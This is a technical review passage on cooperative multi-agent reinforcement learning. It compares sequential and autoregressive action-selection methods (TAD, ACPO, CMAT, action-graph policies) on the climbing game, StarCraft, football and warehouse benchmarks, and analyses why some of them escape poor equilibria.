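| Pair | IPPO (%) | SRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 0.6B | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| 0.5B and 3B | 64.9 | 68.4 |
| 0.5B and 4B | 84.5 | 87.2 |
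| 0.6B and 3B | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| 0.6B and 4B | 71.0 | 84.8 |
| 3B and 4B | 70.6 | 73.2 |

Neither method had an entropy bonus here, so extra randomness doesn't explain the gains. When exactly one model was right after the first round, SRPO pairs more often finished with both right and less often with both wrong. The Qwen models also did 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points better when paired with an untrained Llama model. The joint score partly rewards a weak model for adopting a strong partner's answer, which may be why the 0.5B and 4B pair did better than the 3B and 4B pair.

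These results are a good reason to use some risk aversion in agents that will meet people or separately trained partners. For a fixed team, it is better to add risk aversion after the team has found a good joint policy, and to check that the return doesn't fall. Even a team that already plays (1, 1) in the climbing game can lose its payoff of 11 when risk aversion is added. If each agent still plays each of its other actions in 1 per cent of rounds, both agents prefer the safe third action once τ reaches about 0.15.

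## Letting agents choose in sequence during training

A team gets stuck at the payoff of 7 in the climbing game because agent 2 can't answer row 1 differently from row 2. It has a single set of column probabilities, whatever agent 1 does. If agent 1 picks first during training and agent 2 sees the pick, agent 2 can learn a separate reply to each row. (HAPPO takes turns in a different sense. It updates the agents one after another, but they still choose without seeing each other's actions.)

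### The climbing game in two steps

When agent 1 chooses first, agent 2 faces a separate problem for each row. Its best replies to rows 1, 2 and 3 are columns 1, 2 and 3 respectively, for rewards of 11, 7 and 5. Agent 1 then only has to compare those three rewards, and picks row 1. Pareto Actor-Critic compares the same numbers but gets them by assuming ideal partners, whereas here agent 2 actually gives these replies. If agent 2 chooses first, its columns are worth 11, 7 and 6, and the team again gets 11.

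At the start of training, agent 2 replies at random, so row 3 has the highest average reward and agent 1 starts to choose it more often. But agent 2 improves its reply to row 1 every time agent 1 plays that row. If both agents use softmax policies and follow the exact gradient from a uniform start, the probability of row 1 falls from 0.33 to about 0.26. By then agent 2 replies well enough to make row 1 the best choice, and the team goes on to reach the reward of 11.

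The same change removes the valley around (2, 2). Suppose agent 1 plays row 1 in 1 per cent of rounds and row 2 in the rest, and agent 2 answers both with column 2. If agent 2 switches to column 1 only when agent 1 plays row 1, the expected reward rises by 0.41. Row 1 is then worth 11, so agent 1 gains by playing it more. Both changes raise the team's reward, whereas with product policies the first agent to change its policy lowers it.

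Improvement can still be very slow. Agent 2 learns its reply to row 1 only when agent 1 plays that row, and agent 1 has reason to play row 1 less often until that reply improves. Choosing in sequence therefore works best from the start of training, with enough exploration that agent 1 keeps playing every row.

### Transformation and Distillation

Ye and colleagues turn this idea into Transformation and Distillation (TAD), a general method for fully observed tasks. The transformation replaces each time step with n smaller ones, one for each agent. After k agents have chosen, the state of the new task is the original state plus their choices, (s, a₁, …, aₖ). Each choice before the last is added to the state and earns no reward. After the last agent chooses, the team receives the reward r(s, a) for the joint action a and moves to the next state as in the original task. Since one decision-maker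 could make all these choices in turn, the new task is an ordinary single-agent problem.

The discount factor has to change too, or the extra steps would make later rewards count for too little. TAD uses

γ′ = γ^(1/n)

so that n small steps discount a reward as much as one original step. The reward for a joint action now arrives n − 1 small steps after the first choice, which multiplies every policy's return by γ^((n−1)/n). With two agents and γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.995. (The paper's main text has this constant upside down, but its appendix has it right.) The factor is the same for all policies, so the best policy in the new task is also the best in the original.

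The optimality theorem follows directly, so any single-agent algorithm that provably finds an optimal policy will find an optimal joint policy when it runs on the transformed task. Ye and colleagues cite tabular Q-learning and softmax policy gradient as examples. The global guarantee for pessimistic multi-agent PPO depends on the same kind of conditional policy.

After training, the agents must act without seeing each other's choices, so TAD distils the sequential policy into separate ones. It first keeps only the most likely action in every situation. The state then determines agent 1's action, so agent 2, which sees the same state, can store just its reply to that action. Agent 3 does the same for the first two, and so on. In the climbing game, agent 1 stores row 1, agent 2 stores column 1, and the replies to rows 2 and 3 are no longer needed. If the sequential policy was optimal, the separate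 policies are too.

The transformation increases the number of cases to learn. Seven agents with six actions each have 279,936 joint actions in a state, while the sequential version has 335,922 combinations of earlier choices and next action. It helps in practice because each decision has only six options, so a network can handle it with six outputs and generalise across the earlier choices.

Longer chains of decisions can also slow learning. Ye and colleagues cite a bound on the number of samples Q-learning needs, which grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). Replacing γ with γ′ makes 1/(1 − γ) about n times larger, so with seven agents this part of the bound grows by a factor of about 2,400. Actual learning may be much faster than the bound. Ye and colleagues also argue that the best possible algorithm would need no more samples on the hardest task, because the transformation can be undone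 with little overhead.

### TAD-PPO on matrix games, StarCraft and football

TAD-PPO applies PPO to the transformed task. All agents share one network, which receives the agent's number and processes the earlier agents' actions with an attention module.

Ye and colleagues first tested it on ten tables, each with five actions per agent and a best reward of 10. They designed five of the tables to contain bad equilibria and filled the other five at random. The random tables are also a hard test, because a random five-by-five table has on average 25/9, or about 2.8, cells where neither agent can gain by changing only its own action. The agents could see which table they were playing. TAD-PPO found the best joint action in all ten, while VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX, MAPPO and HAPPO each failed on at least one.

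The most relevant larger test is a StarCraft map that Ye and colleagues designed themselves. Three allied units face three similar units, a weak Zergling, and a Baneling, which explodes and damages everything around it. The allies can prevent the explosion only if all three shoot the Baneling, but the Zergling is closer. If one ally alone switches to the Baneling, the explosion still happens and the Zergling takes longer to kill, so shooting the Zergling first is an equilibrium. TAD-PPO escaped it after about 4 million steps, while MAPPO stayed in it.

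The gains are less consistent on the standard SMAC maps. In the paper's main comparison of six maps, including the custom one, TAD-PPO beat MAPPO on four and HAPPO on five. It roughly matched MAPPO on SMAC's "hard" maps, where Ye and colleagues see no obvious local optimum. All results are averages over three seeds.

Ye and colleagues highlight the easy map 1c3s5z, where MAPPO levelled off below TAD-PPO's win rate of nearly 100 per cent, and attribute this to a local optimum. But Fu and colleagues, who also built on the MAPPO code, report a median win rate on that map of 97.4 per cent for a shared policy, and 100 per cent when the policy also received the agent's number. MAPPO's lower score in Ye and colleagues' experiments may therefore come from the implementation.

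In Google Research Football, TAD-PPO beat MAPPO in the hardest of three drills, a counterattack with four controlled players. HAPPO did about as well as TAD-PPO in one drill and failed in the other two. In both benchmarks, the separate policies did about as well as the sequential policy they were distilled from.

Training takes longer because the agents have to choose one after another while collecting data. Total training time was 91 per cent longer than MAPPO's with three agents and 176 per cent longer with ten. The distilled policies act as quickly as any others.

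### What distillation can lose

TAD's proof relies on a deterministic sequential policy and full observation. TAD-PPO's distillation instead trains the separate policies to imitate the sequential one, by minimising

KL( π_seq ‖ π₁ × … × πₙ )

where π_seq is the sequential policy. The best fit gives each agent the overall frequencies of its own actions and discards any correlation between agents.

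This is harmless if the sequential policy always plays the same joint action in a given state. But if it plays (1, 3) and (3, 1) equally often in the penalty game, the closest separate policies have each agent choose independently between actions 1 and 3 with equal probability. When k = −100, these policies average −45 instead of 10. Making the sequential policy deterministic before distilling it, as in the proof, avoids this loss.

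No such fix exists when agents see different things, because an earlier agent's action can reveal what it saw. Suppose agent 1 knows which of two doors is safe and agent 2 doesn't. The team earns 10 if both open the safe door, 2 if both wait, and −10 otherwise. During training, agent 2 copies agent 1's choice and the team earns 10. After distillation, agent 2 can no longer see that choice and has to guess, so the team averages 0. Two agents trained without seeing each other's choices could have learned to wait and earn 2.

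The small losses that Ye and colleagues measured may not carry over to tasks like this one. In their football drills, the agents received the simulator's standard 115-number summary of the game, so little was hidden. The returns of the sequential and separate policies are worth comparing after every distillation, because a large gap indicates that the team was relying on information the agents won't have.

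### When several joint policies are equally good

Fu and colleagues use sequential choice for a different purpose. They don't distil the policy, and their agents continue to see earlier choices after training. They write the joint policy as

π(a | o) = π₁(a₁ | o₁) × π₂(a₂ | o₂, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | oₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where oᵢ is agent i's observation. This is called an autoregressive policy, and with full observation it can represent any joint policy.

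Letting agents choose in sequence can't raise the best achievable return in a fully observed task, where a deterministic product policy is already optimal, but it does allow a single policy to mix several optimal plans. In the permutation game, where n agents must all choose different actions, an optimal product policy always plays the same winning combination, so its entropy is zero. An optimal autoregressive policy can play all n! winning combinations equally often, for an entropy of log(n!). Fu and colleagues suggest that this variety is useful for exploration, adapting to other agents and working with people.

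In Bridge, where two agents must swap places across a one-lane bridge, the autoregressive policy learned both solutions, with agent 1 sometimes crossing first and sometimes stepping aside. Its entropy at the ends of the bridge was 0.74, against 0.01 for separate policies. The entropy fell to 0.02 without an extra training technique that also optimises the choices of the first agent alone, the first two agents, and so on.

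The autoregressive policies also found tactics that the other policy gradient methods never did. On one StarCraft map, two marines stood still and took turns shooting, so the enemy kept turning from one to the other and never reached either. However, each agent must broadcast its action before the next can choose, and learning is slower than with separate policies, especially in large teams. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly when the final reward isn't the only goal.

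### Agent-Chained Policy Optimization

TAD requires the agents to see each other's choices while they collect training data. Agent-Chained Policy Optimization (ACPO), from Matsunaga and colleagues, avoids this by giving each agent the earlier agents' action probabilities instead of their actual actions. Agent 2 can compute φ₁, agent 1's action probabilities in state s, by running a copy of agent 1's policy on s. Agent 3 computes φ₁ and φ₂, and so on. Each agent multiplies these probabilities to form a belief about what the earlier agents will do.

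Each agent also has its own critic, and the critics form a chain:

Qᵢ(s, φ₁, …, φᵢ) = γ′ Qᵢ₊₁(s, φ₁, …, φᵢ₊₁) for every agent but the last

Here φᵢ₊₁ is the next agent's response to the probabilities before it. The last agent's critic adds the expected team reward to the discounted value of agent 1's choice in the next state. The discount factor is γ^(1/n), as in TAD.

Matsunaga and colleagues then prove a decomposition theorem for the team's policy gradient:

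∇J = (1/γ′ⁿ⁻¹) Σ E[ ∇log πᵢ(φᵢ | s, φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁) Qᵢ(s, φ₁, …, φᵢ) ]

with the sum running over the agents. Each term needs only one agent's policy and critic, so all agents can update at once and their updates add up to one step on the team's return. The theorem puts no restriction on the form of the team's values, unlike VDN or QMIX. On its own, though, it doesn't guarantee a good destination: the exact steps of independent policy gradient also add up in this way, and they lead to the 7 in the climbing game.

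A separate theorem guarantees that a tabular version of the method reaches the best joint policy. This version alternates between computing every critic exactly and switching each agent to its best action. The paper illustrates it with the game that gives a reward of 5, 10 or 20 for matching on the first, second or third action and −20 for a mismatch. Suppose both agents start out always playing the first action. Agent 1's three actions are then worth 5, −20 and −20, so it keeps playing the first. In the same round, agent 2 learns to match any action agent 1 might take. In the next round, agent 1's actions are therefore worth 5, 10 and 20, so it switches to the third, and agent 2 follows. A team at (2, 2) in the climbing game would reach the reward of 11 in the same way.

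This works because the table contains agent 2's best reply to actions that agent 1 never plays. The theorem therefore assumes full observation and exact values for every state and every possible set of earlier choices. Matsunaga and colleagues also prove that considering only deterministic choices is enough. With that restriction, the problem is the same sequential one that TAD constructs.

### Why the neural version loses the guarantee

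ACPPO, the version of ACPO built on PPO, doesn't keep this guarantee. PPO needs the probabilities of actual actions, so Matsunaga and colleagues replace the exact gradient with a simpler one that treats each agent's belief as fixed. The omitted term, given in their appendix, describes how later agents would respond if an earlier agent changed its policy. That response made agent 1 switch in the tabular example.

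Restoring the missing term wouldn't be enough. In ACPPO, φ₁ is a fixed function of the state, so agent 2 receives the same input whichever action agent 1 draws. The two actions are therefore independent given the state, which makes the team's policy a product policy. So every small change away from (2, 2) in the climbing game still lowers the reward, as in Ye and colleagues' theorem about policy gradient. If agent 1 plays only rows 1 and 2, it must play row 1 about 77 per cent of the time before column 1 becomes agent 2's best reply.

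The chained critics don't change the direction of the update in this game either. ACPPO builds its advantages from one temporal-difference error per agent. For every agent but the last, this error is

γ′ Vᵢ₊₁(s, φ₁, …, φᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁)

With full observation and exact critics, the error is always zero for every agent but the last, because φᵢ follows from the state and adds no information. The last agent's error equals the one MAPPO uses. Each agent's advantage is therefore MAPPO's advantage multiplied by a constant, so ACPPO should also settle on the 7. Matsunaga and colleagues solve their matrix game only with the tabular version. Running ACPPO on the climbing game would quickly test this prediction.

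ACPPO nevertheless does well on larger tasks. Using MAPPO's hyperparameters, it had the highest return on every task in the warehouse benchmark RWARE over ten seeds. Its lead was largest with eight and twelve robots, especially in the smallest warehouse. When Matsunaga and colleagues kept the beliefs but removed the chained advantages, performance fell to about MAPPO's level.

The chained advantages therefore matter in practice, probably because the conditions above don't hold in the warehouse. The robots see different things, so an earlier robot's action probabilities carry information about its surroundings. The critics are also learned and imperfect. The gains could come from better value estimates rather than from escaping a poor equilibrium.

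On SMACv2, which randomises StarCraft battles more than SMAC does, the results are closer. These are mean returns over five seeds:

| Battle | VDN | QMIX | HAPPO | ACPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 16.20 | 16.53 | 15.93 | 16.98 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 11.77 | 14.33 | 11.81 | 12.82 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 14.74 | 14.53 | 13.39 | 15.23 |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | 11.59 | 13.50 | 10.57 | 13.98 |
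| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 13.38 | 14.61 | 10.77 | 13.52 |

ACPPO beat HAPPO in all five battles, and Matsunaga and colleagues report that it also beat MAPPO. QMIX was ahead of ACPPO in both Zerg battles, and ACPPO led QMIX in the other three by less than the combined standard errors. On the simulated robots of Multi-agent MuJoCo, ACPPO matched or beat the other methods on every task. A version built on TD3, which learns from stored data, did about as well as or better than MADDPG and a turn-by-turn version of TD3.

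ACPO's agents have to keep predicting each other after training. If they don't share one network, each needs copies of the policies before it in the order, and changing one agent's policy means replacing every copy of it. The last agent has to run the earlier policies in sequence, and the total number of extra network evaluations grows with the square of the team size, reaching 66 per step for twelve agents. When agents see different things, they can't compute each other's action probabilities exactly, so each trains an additional network to predict those probabilities from its own history.

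Training on RWARE took 23 hours with twelve robots, compared with 16 for MAPPO and 82 for HAPPO. With two robots it took 14 hours, compared with 4 for MAPPO, so the overhead relative to MAPPO was largest for the smallest team.

### Which agent should choose first

In theory, any order leads to the same best return, but some orders make learning easier. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, illustrate this with a problem for the multi-agent transformer (MAT), a 2022 method whose agents choose in sequence both during and after training. (They are a different group from the two Zhao teams behind OptiMAPPO and pessimistic multi-agent PPO.) Their game has these rewards:

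| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −100 | 100 |

Suppose agent 1 chooses first and plays B, and agent 2 replies with A. Agent 2 learns from the −100 reward to avoid that reply, which is useful, but agent 1 also learns to avoid B. Agent 1 may then stop playing B before agent 2 has learned the right reply.

This trap depends on bad luck or large updates. Against random replies, A is worth 0.5 to agent 1 on average and B is worth 0, so agent 1 prefers A only slightly. Agent 2's two replies to B differ by 200, so it learns the right one much faster than agent 1 moves towards A. Once agent 2 answers B with B more than 50.5 per cent of the time, agent 1 prefers B. If agent 2 chooses first, the problem doesn't arise, because B averages 50 and A averages −49.5.

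Zhao and colleagues also argue that sequential methods can only guarantee a Nash equilibrium, but the theorems they cite are about updating agents in turn, as HAPPO does. If agent 2 instead sees agent 1's choice before acting, the team doesn't get stuck at (A, A), because agent 2 can improve its reply to B without lowering the team's return.

Some methods learn the order along with the policy, but with seven agents there are 5,040 possible orders to search. Fu and colleagues instead draw a new random order at every time step, which keeps the network from depending on any one order.

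### Simultaneous choice with a shared context

Zhao and colleagues avoid the question of order with the consensus multi-agent transformer (CMAT). One network reads all the agents' observations and produces a list of numbers, c, which is meant to represent a shared plan. All agents then choose at once, each using c and its own features:

π(a | o) = π₁(a₁ | o, c) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o, c)

If c were random, it could coordinate the agents the way a shared coin toss would. In the penalty game, the agents could play (1, 3) for one value of c and (3, 1) for another. But CMAT computes c deterministically from the observations, and Zhao and colleagues leave a random version to future work. In a one-step game, c is therefore the same in every round, and the agents again follow a product policy. CMAT removes the dependence on order, but nothing in its design should move a team from the payoff of 7 to the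 payoff of 11 in the climbing game. Zhao and colleagues claim no stronger convergence guarantee for it.

CMAT beat MAT, MAPPO, HAPPO and a version of MAT with a learned order in most of nine tasks, three each from StarCraft, Multi-agent MuJoCo and Google Research Football. Two fine-tuned versions came first in all nine, but they started from fully trained CMAT policies, so they had more training than the other methods. CMAT needs a central controller that sees everything, so it suits jobs like dispatching taxis better than controlling robots that have to act on their own.

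*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) also lets agents choose at the same time after sharing information. Its network has a node for every action of every agent, and each node's features come from the action and the agent's observation. Attention layers pass messages between the nodes, and each agent receives a summary of how its actions fit with everyone else's. The agents exchange these messages before acting, both during training and afterward.

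In the main test, a team of six agents succeeds only if the two with the highest private signals act and the other four do not. If each agent acts whenever its own signal exceeds a common threshold, the team succeeds at most 32.9 per cent of the time. Action-graph policies succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time. The other methods ranged from 23.2 to 45.0 per cent, and the highest was DCG, whose agents also exchange messages when they act.

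The difficulty comes from hidden information, although Gupta and colleagues present it as a limit on what independent policies can coordinate. They calculate, for example, that if exactly two of five drones must climb, independent policies succeed at most 34.56 per cent of the time, but this assumes that every drone climbs with the same probability. If two particular drones always climb and the others never do, the policies succeed every time. The task with private signals is harder because the right pair changes from round to round, and no agent can identify it without knowing the others' signals.

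Removing the links between different agents' actions lowered the success rate to about the level of the other methods, which fits this explanation. In the climbing game, the agents have nothing private to share, so their summaries would be the same in every round. Action-graph policies are therefore a good choice when a team can communicate and its agents see different things. They don't address the case where every agent already sees the full state and the team still settles on the 7.
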